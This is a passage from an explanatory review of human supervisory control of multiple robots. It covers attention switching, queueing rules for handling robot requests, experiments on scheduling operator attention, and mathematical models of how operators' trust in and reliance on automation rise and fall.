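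The researchers also calculated how strongly each activity attracted attention. They divided its share of the gaze shifts from one robot to the other by its share of the viewing time. An activity that took 10% of the time but drew 20% of the shifts would score 2. Precise gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

People who watched the same setting agreed fairly well about which actions drew their attention. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.54 to 0.70 within the three groups of four, but only 0.24 across all twelve people. Some people watched a few views closely, while others spread their attention widely.

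Half of the participants ranked what the robot was doing as the most important influence on their gaze, four chose visual features of the scene, and two chose the task. Some shifts of gaze were deliberate checks on the other robot, while others were reactions, as when one person noticed a large bottle-like object and wanted to verify what it was. Another participant got bored when a robot became stuck and started paying attention again when it seemed to discover something new. A supervisor would need to attend to the stuck robot because it needs help. The participants could not free it, though, so they had less reason to keep watching than a real operator would.

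These explanations are tentative. To keep participants engaged, the researchers told them to talk aloud to the robots, and differences in how they did so may have affected where they looked. Each person also watched a different pairing of clips. One participant could not tell whether the replay helped them remember or made them "fake remember". The study therefore shows that people's gaze differed during one session, but it does not establish that each operator has a lasting style. Zhou and colleagues hope that designers will eventually adapt robots' behaviour to an operator's profile, but they have not yet tried this.

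### The cost of switching

Switching attention to another unit can take several steps. In the search-robot simulation that researchers at Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon used, an operator who spotted a victim on a small camera picture had to select the robot, find it on the map by its colour or number, and work out which way its camera was facing before marking the victim's position. Some operators drove the robot a little way to see which way it moved on the map.

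Suppose the delivery operator watches three robots in rotation and needs two seconds to get oriented after each switch. If each look then lasts four seconds, a full round takes 18 seconds, and the operator spends a third of it getting oriented. With ten-second looks that share falls to a sixth, but each robot goes unwatched for 26 seconds instead of 14. It therefore makes sense to keep looks short when the robots can get into trouble quickly and to lengthen them when the displays are hard to read.

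### The operator as a server

When units report their own problems, the operator's main task is to answer requests, which engineers can model with queueing theory. The operator is the server, like a clerk at a counter, and each request is a job. Senders and colleagues had already proposed a queueing model for dials. When two dials need attention at once, one has to wait, and the operator may miss something on it in the meantime. The longer the queue, the longer units wait, which lowers fan-out.

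Queueing theory offers rules for choosing the next job. Suppose three delivery robots request help within seconds of one another. Robot 1 is first and needs three minutes of work, Robot 3 is second and needs six, and Robot 5 is third and needs one.

| Rule | Order of help | Minutes each robot waits, in that order | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 1, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 9 | 12 |
| Shortest job first | 5, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 4 | 5 |
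| Longest job first | 3, 1, 5 | 0, 6, 9 | 15 |

The operator works for ten minutes in every case. Shortest job first produces the smallest total wait because fewer robots are waiting when the operator starts the long job. With an open list, which shows all the requests and leaves the choice to the operator, the total wait could range from 5 to 15 minutes.

Shortest job first requires a good estimate of how long each job will take, and it gives every robot's delay equal weight. If Robot 3 is carrying medicine and each minute it waits does ten times as much harm as a minute's wait for the others, helping the shortest job first results in 41 units of harm, while helping Robot 3 first and then the others in order of length results in 13. *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* (Sycara and Lewis) describes a similar case with two ground vehicles. One has rolled over, needs a lot of help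 and can do nothing until it gets it. The other cannot get through a narrow gap, but it is still of some use while it waits because it keeps searching an area that is already largely covered.

An operator can also vary how much help each robot gets. In one of the models Sycara and Lewis describe, the operator may spend longer on a robot when few robots need help, so that it can run longer alone, and give quicker help when several are waiting. Using both levels of service was never worse than using only one. Like the fan-out formulas, these models assume that the robots work independently.

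A list of requests also leaves out silent failures. An older model by Carbonell, which Eisma and colleagues summarize in their 2018 paper, accounts for these by treating each look at one instrument as a delay in looking at the others. Under this model, the operator should look where the risk is highest. Risk is the chance that something has gone wrong since the last look, multiplied by what it would cost. Suppose Robot 4 has a 1% chance per minute of losing its way, which would cost £50, and the operator last looked at it ten minutes ago. Its risk is about £5. If Robot 2 has a 5% chance per minute of a problem that would cost £5, and the operator looked at it one minute ago, its risk is £0.25. Robot 4 should therefore get the next look, even though Robot 2 has trouble more often.

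### Showing one request or all of them

All these ordering rules assume that operators can help a robot they are told to help as efficiently as one they chose themselves. Lewis, Chien and colleagues call this the attention scheduling hypothesis in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, and report two experiments that tested it with simulated robots searching an office-like building for victims. The robots followed set routes while the operator watched their camera feeds and marked each victim on a map. At certain points a robot failed, and the operator had to drive it to its next waypoint before it could continue by itself.

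In the first experiment, each participant ran six robots for 15 minutes under each of three conditions. In one, the display gave no alarms. In another, an open list showed the status of every robot. In the third, the display showed one failure at a time, in order of arrival, until the operator had dealt with it. Operators could declare a robot dead if it was beyond help, so that it would not block the queue. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should not have mattered, and the hypothesis was that operators would do as well with the one-at-a-time display as with the open list.

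Thirty people provided usable data. The conditions did not differ in the area searched, the number of victims found or overall workload, but people responded fastest with the open list. The delays between a victim appearing on camera and the operator selecting that robot totaled 1,303 seconds with the open list, 1,548 with single requests and 1,559 with no alarms. The time taken to reach failed robots totaled 933 seconds with the open list, 1,120 with single requests and 1,210 with no alarms.

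The second experiment used failures with different repair times, so that shortest job first could have an advantage. Thirty new participants ran eight robots, which could now fail in four ways. A robot might get stuck, lose its camera picture, respond two or three seconds late, or stop updating its position on the map. The researchers timed ten other people on these repairs beforehand and found that map failures took longest. One display showed the open list, another showed one request at a time, in order of arrival, and a third showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair time.

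| Average per session | Open list | Shortest job first | First in, first out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed on camera | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

People again found about the same number of victims in every condition. Those using first in, first out made the fewest repairs, placed the most false marks and missed the fewest victims. Lewis and colleagues suggest that they had more attention left for the cameras because they did not have to monitor the robots and choose among them. People using the open list may also have had more chances to miss a victim, because their robots travelled slightly farther (321 metres against 293, a difference that was not statistically significant) and could have brought more victims into view.

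The researchers have drawn different conclusions from these results. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, found that shortest job first was statistically indistinguishable from the best condition on every measure except missed victims, where it came in the middle. They concluded that operators' attention "can be effectively scheduled", and Sycara and Lewis agree. In the later paper on task switching, Lewis and colleagues write that the two experiments together fail to confirm the hypothesis. Both conclusions fit the data. A good computer-chosen order did roughly as well as the operators' own choices, which is enough to make scheduling practical, but the hypothesis predicted that it would do better.

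### Why one request at a time did worse

Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results of the single-request displays. The first, drawn from psychological research on task switching, is that people switch less efficiently when they have not chosen the new task. A forced switch may also send the operator to a distant part of the building, where they have to rebuild their situation awareness from scratch. The second explanation is disuse, meaning that operators may ignore the computer's choice if it conflicts with what they were planning to do.

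The evidence that operators work less efficiently when they can't choose which robot to attend to is mixed. In the second experiment, people took about 50% longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot with the first-in, first-out display than with the open list, which suggests that they had a poorer grasp of where the robot was. In the first experiment, however, marking took slightly longer with the open list (17.6 seconds) than with single requests (16 seconds). The time to repair a failed robot after selecting it also did not differ significantly between the three displays, although forced switches should have lengthened it if they make people less efficient.

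The experiments also changed two things at once. The open list let people choose which request to handle and showed them the state of the whole team, while the single-request display removed both the choice and the information needed to plan. Someone who can see that two robots are stuck in neighbouring rooms can plan to help one after the other, or finish marking a victim before starting a long repair. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing the full list but dictating the order. If people did as well as with a free choice, the missing information would better explain the difference between the displays.

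In the second experiment, the order of repairs affected performance. First in, first out could send the operator into a long map repair while quick jobs waited. Shortest job first kept most interruptions brief and tended to group similar repairs. It recovered most of the lost performance, even though it gave operators no more choice than first in, first out. Any harm from taking the decision away from operators must therefore have been small enough for a better order to offset most of it.

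Participants reported more frustration when they had to choose from the open list than when they used either single-request display, although they rated their overall workload the same.

### Computing where the operator should look

Shortest job first ranks jobs only by length. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) built a model that calculates how different choices affect a whole mission, described in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*.

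In their eight-minute simulated mission, the operator sent robots into a maze-like building to collect 22 tokens and had to get the robots out before time ran out. To pick up a token, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for searching camera images. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

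Sixteen people played with two, four, six and eight robots. The number of tokens collected levelled off at about six robots, while the number of lost robots kept rising, so teams of four to six robots scored best. With eight robots, people could have matched their six-robot scores by leaving two outside, but only three did. The others tended to send in too many robots and then spent the last minute hurrying them out without tokens.

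The model takes four things from recordings of such sessions:

- how a robot's state changes while the operator works with it, including how long the interaction lasts
- how its state changes while the operator neglects it
- how long the operator takes to decide which robot to help next
- which robot the operator picks in each situation

A computer can use these to simulate the mission many times and estimate the average score. The researchers then keep the first three fixed, replace the operator's choices with a different plan, and rerun the simulation to predict how the team would have scored.

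The researchers divided the mission into eight one-minute periods. At any moment each robot was in one of five states, such as needing a destination, needing a new route or making good progress. A plan ranks these states for each minute, and an operator following it helps a robot in the highest-ranked state first. Robots making good progress always come last, which leaves 24 ways to rank the other four states. Over eight minutes there are 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible plans. The researchers searched for the best one with a genetic algorithm, which kept the two best plans in a group of 35, altered and recombined the rest, and repeated the process.

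For eight robots, the winning plan gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes, which people had mistakenly been doing. In minutes two to five, it favoured jobs the robots could not do themselves over improving their routes. The model predicted that this plan would gain more than one token per mission, cut the number of lost robots by more than half and raise the score by nearly three points. The plan also gave high priority to changing routes in the first minute, but the researchers could not see why that would help.

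### Guiding the operator or choosing for them

Crandall and colleagues tested the plan with 12 people, who each ran eight robots in three modes. In Manual mode, the operator chose which robot to attend to. In Guided mode, the operator still chose, but the display highlighted the recommended robots in orange. In Auto mode, the operator clicked "Next" and the computer picked the robot, although the operator could switch off a recommendation and get another.

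The plan did not raise scores. Average scores were somewhat lower in Auto mode than in the other two modes, but the differences were far from statistically significant. The model had also predicted Auto mode badly.

Someone upgraded the computer after the first study, which unintentionally made the mouse wheel more sensitive. In a later study, people found cities on the map in 15 seconds instead of 20, and the original predictions were useless until the researchers put the new times into the model.

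The other reason was that interactions in Auto mode lasted on average 1.6 seconds longer than the ones the researchers had used to build the model. When the computer chose the robot, people sometimes had to spend extra time working out what was happening to it. The model had assumed that the order in which robots got help would not affect how long the help took. After the researchers entered the longer times, its predictions matched the results well, but nobody could have known those times before trying the plan on people.

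This finding is also relevant to the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon results. Operators usually begin to understand a robot's problem while choosing which robot to help, so an interface that chooses for them removes some of that preparation. This would slow interactions even if people did not mind being told what to do.

Eight of the 12 operators liked Auto mode least, and many were frustrated that they could not help a robot the computer had not recommended. Eight preferred Guided mode, and several said its highlights drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Operators in this mode followed the recommendations only loosely, matching them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in Manual mode, where they could not see the recommendations, and 30% for random choices. Nine of the 12 did not think the recommendations were ideal or important.

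Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model should guide operators but leave them free to ignore bad advice, which can limit the damage when small changes in equipment or behaviour make the model's predictions wrong. The researchers recommend looking for plans that are good enough and leave room for the operator's judgement, instead of a single optimal plan.

The argument from fragile predictions is convincing. The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that guidance improves performance, because Guided mode did not score significantly better than Manual or Auto, and 12 people are too few to detect a modest benefit. Auto mode also had an advantage, since people rated their mental workload lower than in either of the other modes. An eight-minute mission is too short to show whether, on a long shift, the lower workload would be worth a small loss in score or would encourage complacency.

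The advice may also have addressed the wrong decision. It told people which robot to help next, but much of their trouble with eight robots came from having too many inside the building. An instruction to leave two at the door would have addressed that problem directly, and it would not have depended on how quickly people could find a city on a map.

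## How reliance on a single unit rises and falls

An operator who has opened Robot 2's camera still has to decide whether to leave the robot in automatic control or drive it by hand. Gao and Lee's mathematical model of this decision calculates trust, self-confidence and reliance step by step as a unit gets better or worse. The model, called extended decision field theory, builds on a model of single choices that the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993.

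### A single choice under uncertainty

In decision field theory, a person makes an uncertain choice by shifting attention between the things that might happen. Gao and Lee give the example of an operator who may face either a fault in the automation or a fault that impairs manual control. An operator who chooses automatic control loses 500 points in the first case and gains 500 in the second. An operator who chooses manual control gains 200 points in the first case and loses 200 in the second.

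If 60% of the operator's attention is on an automation fault, automatic control seems to be worth −100 points (0.6 × −500 + 0.4 × 500) and manual control +40, so manual control is ahead by 140. If that share drops to 40%, automatic control is ahead by 140. The operator keeps a running total of these differences as their attention shifts, and makes a decision once the total passes a threshold. A high threshold makes decisions slow and careful.

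The original theory models a single decision, but an operator has to decide repeatedly. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that carry over from one decision to the next. They also changed how preference grows so that, with enough time, it settles at the real difference between the two options, whereas in the original theory it settles at a multiple of that difference.

### The equations

The model represents capability as a single number, C. The operator does not know C and has only a belief about it, B. While the operator can observe the capability, the belief moves towards it by a fraction 1/b1 at each step:

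B(n) = B(n−1) + (C(n−1) − B(n−1)) / b1

b1 depends on how clearly the display shows what is going on. The belief closes the whole gap in one step when b1 = 1, and a tenth of the remaining gap per step when b1 = 10.

While the operator cannot observe the capability, the belief drifts back towards its starting value, B(0), by a fraction 1/b0:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (B(0) − B(n−1)) / b0

There is one belief about the automation and another about manual control. Trust, T, follows the first belief, and self-confidence, SC, follows the other:

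T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B_auto(n) + noise

SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n−1) + s × B_manual(n) + noise

The rate s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 0.5, half of the new trust comes from the old trust and half from the current belief. The noise stands for everything else that affects the operator's attitudes, such as wandering attention.

Preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence:

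P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

The operator switches to automatic control when P rises above a threshold θ and to manual control when P falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

### A worked example

Suppose Robot 2 has been working perfectly in automatic control, with a capability of 1.0, and the operator can drive it with a capability of 0.8. The operator's beliefs are accurate, so trust is 1.0, self-confidence is 0.8 and preference is 0.2. A sensor then fails and the robot's capability drops to 0.3. With s = 0.5, θ = 0.27 and no noise, the operator takes over when trust falls below 0.53.

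With a perfectly clear display (b1 = 1), the belief drops to 0.3 at the first step. Trust is then 0.65, halfway between 1.0 and 0.3, and the preference is −0.15. At the second step, trust falls to 0.475 and the preference to −0.325, so the operator takes over. The table shows how the preference changes with less clear displays.

| Step | Preference, b1 = 1 | Preference, b1 = 2 | Preference, b1 = 10 |
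|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −0.33 (takes over) | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 3 | | −0.28 (takes over) | 0.06 |
| 11 | | | −0.25 |
| 12 | | | −0.28 (takes over) |

By step 2, driving by hand is a much better choice in all three columns. The operator with the poorest display keeps relying on a failing robot for another ten steps, even though they are as willing to take over as the other operators.

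### Inertia

Trust has inertia when it lags behind a unit's actual performance. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found this inertia in experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant, where a fault affected trust over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. Operators also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so distrust affected both where they looked and what they switched off.

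In extended decision field theory, the delay before a takeover has three causes. The operator's belief about the automation's capability lags behind its actual capability, trust lags behind that belief, and a threshold keeps the operator from acting on a small difference between trust and self-confidence.

These causes can be hard to tell apart by watching the operator. Suppose the display is perfectly clear (b1 = 1), but the operator's trust moves only a tenth of the way towards their belief at each step (s = 0.1). This operator takes over Robot 2 at step 11, almost as late as the operator with the poor display, but a better display would help only the latter. To find out which problem an operator has, an experimenter could ask separately how well the operator thinks the robot is working and how much they trust it.

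Inertia also lets short faults pass without a takeover. With b1 = 10, a fault that clears after ten steps lowers trust to about 0.57 and never triggers the switch. A record of only the control settings would show no effect, although the operator is now much closer to taking over.

### All-or-nothing use

In the experiment that Gao and Lee used to test the model, people tended to use automatic control for either all of a four-minute trial or none of it. The threshold explains this pattern. After the operator takes over Robot 2 at a preference of about −0.28, they will not switch back until preference rises to 0.27, and ordinary fluctuations are too small to raise it that far.

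Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore use different modes, so a trust rating alone cannot show which mode an operator is using. If both operators have a preference of 0.1, for example, each stays in their current mode, whether that is driving by hand or relying on the robot.

Over many simulated operators, the chance of using automatic control follows an S-shaped curve:

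chance of automatic control = 100% / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (P + 0.09)))

When trust equals self-confidence, the simulated operators have a 61% chance of using automatic control, because they start with a bias towards it. The chance rises to 88% when trust is higher by 0.3 and falls to 25% when self-confidence is higher by 0.3. Earlier experiments with people found a curve of the same shape.

Without noise, the threshold can also keep an operator in manual control permanently. If an engineer repairs Robot 2 in the worked example, its advantage over manual control is again 0.2, which is less than the 0.27 needed to switch back. In Gao and Lee's simulations, random noise sometimes pushes the preference past the threshold, so the simulated operators eventually return to automation.

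### Why trust can be slow to recover

Recovery depends on whether the operator can see how well the automation is working while they are not using it. To compare the two cases without noise, suppose the operator's capability in driving Robot 2 is lower, at 0.6, so that the robot has a large enough advantage when it works normally. Suppose also that b1 = 2, b0 = 50, and the engineer repairs the robot after step 20.

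The operator takes over at step 7 in both cases. If they can always see how well the automation is doing, as with the robot's obstacle detector, their belief starts rising as soon as the repair ends, and they switch back at step 25.

If the operator can judge the automation only while using it, as with the steering, the repair has no effect on their belief about it. That belief gradually returns towards its starting value of 1.0, closing a fiftieth of the remaining gap at each step, and the operator does not switch back to the automation until step 91.

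The operator goes back to the robot because they have gradually forgotten the bad experience, not because they have learned anything, and would do so at step 91 even if nobody had repaired it. In this version of the model, whether an operator goes back depends on the capability they expected before first using the robot. An operator who had expected only 0.5 would never go back, because their belief would drift towards 0.5 and stay below their self-confidence.

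In Gao and Lee's simulation, the two types of automation produced the same reliance until a fault ended. Operators then returned sooner to automation that they could always observe. Gao and Lee suggest that this could help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Trust did not fully recover after a pump's automation improved, whereas in other studies people returned to automation as soon as it recovered. The explanation is reasonable, but those experiments used different tasks and did not vary observability by itself.

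If operators learn about a repair only by using the unit, then telling them about it or asking them to try the unit briefly should restore their reliance faster than waiting would. A trial run of the repaired Robot 2 on an empty street would give the operator evidence of how it now performs, with little risk.

### The test on the pasteurisation plant

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from a 2002 experiment by Katrina See. Twenty-four people ran a simulated plant like the one in Lee's earlier experiments, trying to produce as much orange juice as possible without burning or recirculating it. Each four-minute trial began under automatic control, which participants could switch off at any time.

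Each person completed 38 trials over three days. The second and third days each began with six trials without faults, followed by ten with faults that grew larger from trial to trial. The faults affected automatic control on one day and manual control on the other, and half of the people had the automation faults first. Some people heard continuous sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. The two types of sound and two fault orders made four conditions.

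Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials. For each trial, they compared how many real and simulated operators spent none, some or all of the time in automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance.

| Condition | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Noise, automation faults first | 74% |
| Sound, automation faults first | 77% |
| Noise, manual faults first | 77% |
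| Sound, manual faults first | 79% |

The model also reproduced people's ratings of trust, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. Its results for self-confidence were more mixed, with correlations above 0.8 except for people who heard noise and had manual faults first, where the correlation was 0.47. Gao and Lee attribute much of that mismatch to one participant, whose self-confidence fell sharply when the faults began. Their averages for the matching sound condition come from only six people, so one unusual person can have a large effect.

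### Which parts of the model the data support

Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by rules from the original theory and partly by trying values and keeping those that fit the data. For example, they set b1 to 2 for the sounds and 10 for the noise because people had sensed the automation's capability better with the sounds. They took s = 0.5 from an earlier study of a similar plant. They did some of the tuning on the same data they used to test the model, so the percentages do not show how well it would predict a new group of operators.

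Gao and Lee also changed one parameter at a time and recalculated the fit for people who heard the sounds and had manual faults first. This gives a better idea of which parts of the model matter.

| Change | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Perfectly clear display (b1 = 1) | 80% |
| Almost unreadable display (b1 = 100) | 35% |
| Trust ignores new beliefs (s = 0) | 38% |
| Trust follows belief at once (s = 1) | 77% |
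| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| No noise | 48% |

The threshold matters because without it, simulated operators switch back and forth during a trial, which real people rarely did. With a very high threshold, they never switch. The data also rule out trust that does not depend on experience.

But removing the lag between belief and trust worsens the model's predictions by only two percentage points. In this condition, a model in which people acted on their current belief about the automation would have predicted their switching nearly as well, and it would still produce some inertia because of the threshold and the lag in the belief itself. The evidence for trust as a separate, slower-moving attitude therefore comes mainly from people's ratings rather than their switching.

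The experiment is also a weak test of what happens when people can judge automation only while using it. Every trial began in automatic control, so participants could always check how well the automation was working, and Gao and Lee treated it as always observable. Participants could observe manual control only while using it. Changing b0, which governs the drift back to the starting belief, improved the model's fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three. The plant data therefore neither confirm nor contradict the model's prediction that trust recovers slowly.

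Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number describes capability only crudely. They calculated it from the size of the faults, which they knew because the experimenters had created them. Nobody has such a number for a real delivery robot, which may be excellent on wide pavements and poor in crowds. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) also notes that models of how trust changes often contain components that are hard to measure.

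The model also has only one operator, who either uses automatic control or does not. Gao and Lee expected that researchers could extend it to several operators and several units.

### Later models of taking over

A threshold model that fits past reliance well may still predict future reliance poorly. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a threshold model to each of 16 people who drove through construction zones in a simulator. The model tracks the driver's trust, perceived risk and workload. It predicts that a driver will use the automation when trust or workload is above that driver's threshold for it, or when perceived risk is below the driver's risk threshold. The drivers rated all three at red lights and stop signs. The automation never failed, but nobody told the drivers that it wouldn't.

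The fitted model gave the correct mode more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the model never predicted a switch for three of those 13. It was 100% correct for two of the three because they stayed in one mode.

Jeevanandam and Jain then took the seven drivers whose data the model described best, fitted the model to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. Its predictions were more than 80% correct for four of the drivers. For one driver, about five minutes of driving was enough to predict all three later takeovers. For the other three drivers, accuracy was only 67%, 41% and 36%. One of these three had reported no change in workload during the first half, so the model had no data for estimating how workload affected that person.

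Among the drivers whose ratings the model fitted well, trust tended to change most slowly and perceived risk most quickly. A driver might therefore take over at a construction zone because it looks dangerous, even though their trust in the car has barely changed. Gao and Lee's model has no separate term for risk, so it would have to represent the takeover as a change in trust, self-confidence or the threshold.

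Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* that extended decision field theory also cannot predict how well an operator will do the task, because it takes the operator's capability as given. Morita and colleagues built a simulated operator that steers a vehicle along a winding line. They used ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking that includes the time people need to see things and press keys.

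The simulated operator keeps a score for each mode, automatic and manual, and the score drops when the vehicle leaves the line. The operator can switch only if the other mode's score is at least as high, a rule taken from Gao and Lee's comparison of trust and self-confidence. Morita and colleagues checked the results against 63 people who had steered for 40 seconds under each of 25 combinations of automatic and manual capability. With the comparison added, the model explained 94.5% of the variance in the use of automatic control, up from 79%.

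However, the simulated operator switched modes more often than people did. Morita and colleagues suggest that adding emotions such as disappointment might reduce this difference. A simpler possibility is that people switch only when the other mode has a clear advantage, as in Gao and Lee's model. The simulated operator could switch as soon as the scores were equal.

### Relying on remembered experiences

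A model can simulate the rise and fall of reliance without a variable for trust. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues simulated an operator who decides by recalling similar occasions, an approach called instance-based learning. Each memory, or instance, records the situation, the choice and the outcome.

In one modelled task, 16 people looked for a target in aerial images, completing 572 trials each. Before each search, they chose between two kinds of help. An automated aid showed an arrow immediately, but the arrow was right only 70% of the time. A human commander's arrow was always right but took five seconds to appear. The screen showed clues about whether the aid would work. The aid failed when its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

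The simulated operator first works out how easily each memory comes to mind. Memories fade with time, grow stronger with repetition and count for more when the remembered situation resembles the present one. The formula for a memory's activation is:

activation = log(sum of t^(−0.5) over every time the event occurred)

Here t is the time since an occurrence. One occurrence from 4 minutes ago adds 0.5 to the sum. Two occurrences from 16 minutes ago add 0.25 each, for the same total.

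The simulated operator then averages the remembered outcomes, giving the most weight to the memories that come to mind most easily. Suppose three memories of using the aid in similar conditions have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the searches took 3, 3 and 15 seconds. The expected time is 5.4 seconds. If the commander's help usually leads to an 8-second search, the simulated operator picks the aid.

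The simulation's choices about the aid were right about as often as people's. At the end, people's average ratings of the aid's reliability ranged from 74% to 82%, and the simulation's estimates ranged from 77% to 81%. Both were above the true figure of 70%. The simulation did worse than people when the screen showed only one of the two clues. In about half of the cases where it chose the commander, the aid would have worked. Blaha and colleagues think people may have carried over what they learned from other parts of the experiment.

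The model used ACT-R's standard values for all its memory settings, which left less room for tuning than in Gao and Lee's test. However, the researchers chose three artificial memories for the model to start with, including one in which the aid worked quickly and one in which the aid failed.

The timing of failures has a lasting effect in this model. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, added enough failures to lower the aid's reliability from 70% to about 63%. When they scattered the extra failures at random and showed only one clue, the simulated operator chose the commander 40% of the time. This rose to 49% when they put the same number of failures in the first third of the trials. Failures concentrated in the middle third had about the same effect as scattered ones, so the increase came from the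 failures being early rather than close together.

A simulated operator with few good memories of the aid gives each failure a lot of weight. It then chooses the commander more often and has fewer chances to form better memories of the aid. Similarly, Gao and Lee's operator, while driving by hand, cannot learn that the steering has improved. But in the instance-based model, memories fade more slowly as they age, so a bad first week can still affect an operator months later. In Gao and Lee's model, the weight of past experience in a belief about an observable unit shrinks by the same fraction at every step, so early failures soon stop mattering. Nobody has yet tested the simulated effect of early failures with real operators in this task.

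The two kinds of model also suit different decisions. Morita and colleagues argue that recalling memories takes too long for tasks like steering, which require action within a fraction of a second. An operator at the delivery desk has time to remember how Robot 3 did before when deciding whether to let it attempt a difficult street, but not when they see it rolling towards a kerb.

### Different responses to good and bad performance

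In Gao and Lee's model, trust rises and falls at the same rate. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. In the study, 51 people supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. They used a slider to adjust the width of the swarm's formation. A narrower formation detected survivors more reliably but covered ground more slowly. The supervisors also did subtractions as a second task and reported whenever their trust rose or fell, in steps of 5 percentage points.

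Performance was good when the swarm's recent rate of finding survivors was at least half its average rate since the start, and bad otherwise. The equation for trust is:

T(n+1) = A × T(n) + B × performance + G

A, B and G each have one value for good performance and another for bad. The model is called switched-linear because it switches between linear equations. Extra rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

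A is the share of trust that carries over to the next step. Values just below 1 mean strong inertia, and small differences in A compound over steps. After 50 steps, 86% of an initial difference in trust remains if A is 0.997, but only 55% if A is 0.988. Williams and colleagues used A to sort people into three groups.

| Group | Share of people | A, bad performance | A, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|
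| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 | 0.971 |

They describe the pessimistic group as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and the optimistic group as the reverse. Even in the ambivalent group, the response to performance, B, was nearly three times as large when the swarm was doing badly.

The group names are only rough labels. In the pessimistic group, B is negative for both good and bad performance, which by itself would mean that trust falls as the swarm does better. The optimistic group contains only about four people. The data give good reason to model trust as rising and falling at different rates, but they do not establish that there are three types of supervisor.

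Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first session and tested it on the second. A single model for everyone had a larger worst-case error than models fitted to individuals. The pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller worst-case errors than the individual models, which the researchers attribute to people behaving differently in the two sessions. An individual model can fit the quirks of one session too closely. Group size may also have helped, since a group of four is less likely than the whole sample to include someone who is very hard to predict.

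This model predicts reported trust and how the supervisor moves the slider. It does not include switching a unit to manual control, so it cannot replace Gao and Lee's threshold. A designer could combine the two by letting trust fall faster than it rises and keeping the threshold for takeovers. The combined model would predict that the operator abandons Robot 2 sooner after a fault and returns to it later after a repair.

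### Slow change or occasional jumps

All of these models allow trust or expectations to shift a little with each new experience. Evidence from people using AI advice suggests that the smooth curve may come partly from averaging. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people received AI answers to questions about grammar, travel plans and images. After each of the 7,200 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

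On average, these reports changed about half as much as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. This was mainly because 67.3% of the reports did not change at all. The rest moved almost as far as the rule implied. People were more likely to change their report when the result was further from what they had expected.

This difference affects when operators take over. Suppose ten operators each watch a delivery robot get worse. If trust falls gradually in all of them, they will take over at about the same time. If five lose trust immediately and the other five don't lose any, the average trust rating will look the same, but five will take over immediately and the others will keep relying on a failing robot.

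Biswas and colleagues warn that an operator's confidence may change even when their reported confidence does not. Someone whose confidence slips from 80% to 77% may leave the slider at 80. Recording when each operator takes over, as well as what they report, would help distinguish operators whose confidence has not changed from those who rounded their answers.

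## How the behaviour of one unit changes reliance on the others

In the models of taking over, the operator judges each robot by its own record. At the delivery desk, Robot 2's failures might also change what the operator thinks of the other four, even though they are working normally.

### Two predictions

An operator with component-specific trust judges each unit separately, so when one of five robots fails, the operator loses trust only in that robot. With system-wide trust, the operator treats the units as one system and loses trust in all five.

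Suppose Robot 2 completes 60% of its trips without a fault and each of the other four completes 95%. If trust is rated on the same scale, an operator with purely component-specific trust rates Robot 2 at 60 and the others at 95. An operator with purely system-wide trust gives every robot the average, (4 × 95 + 60) / 5 = 88. Real operators may fall between the two.

| Operator's strategy | Trust in Robot 2 | Trust in each of the other four |
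|---|---|---|
| Component-specific | 60 | 95 |
| Halfway between | 74 | 91.5 |
| System-wide | 88 | 88 |

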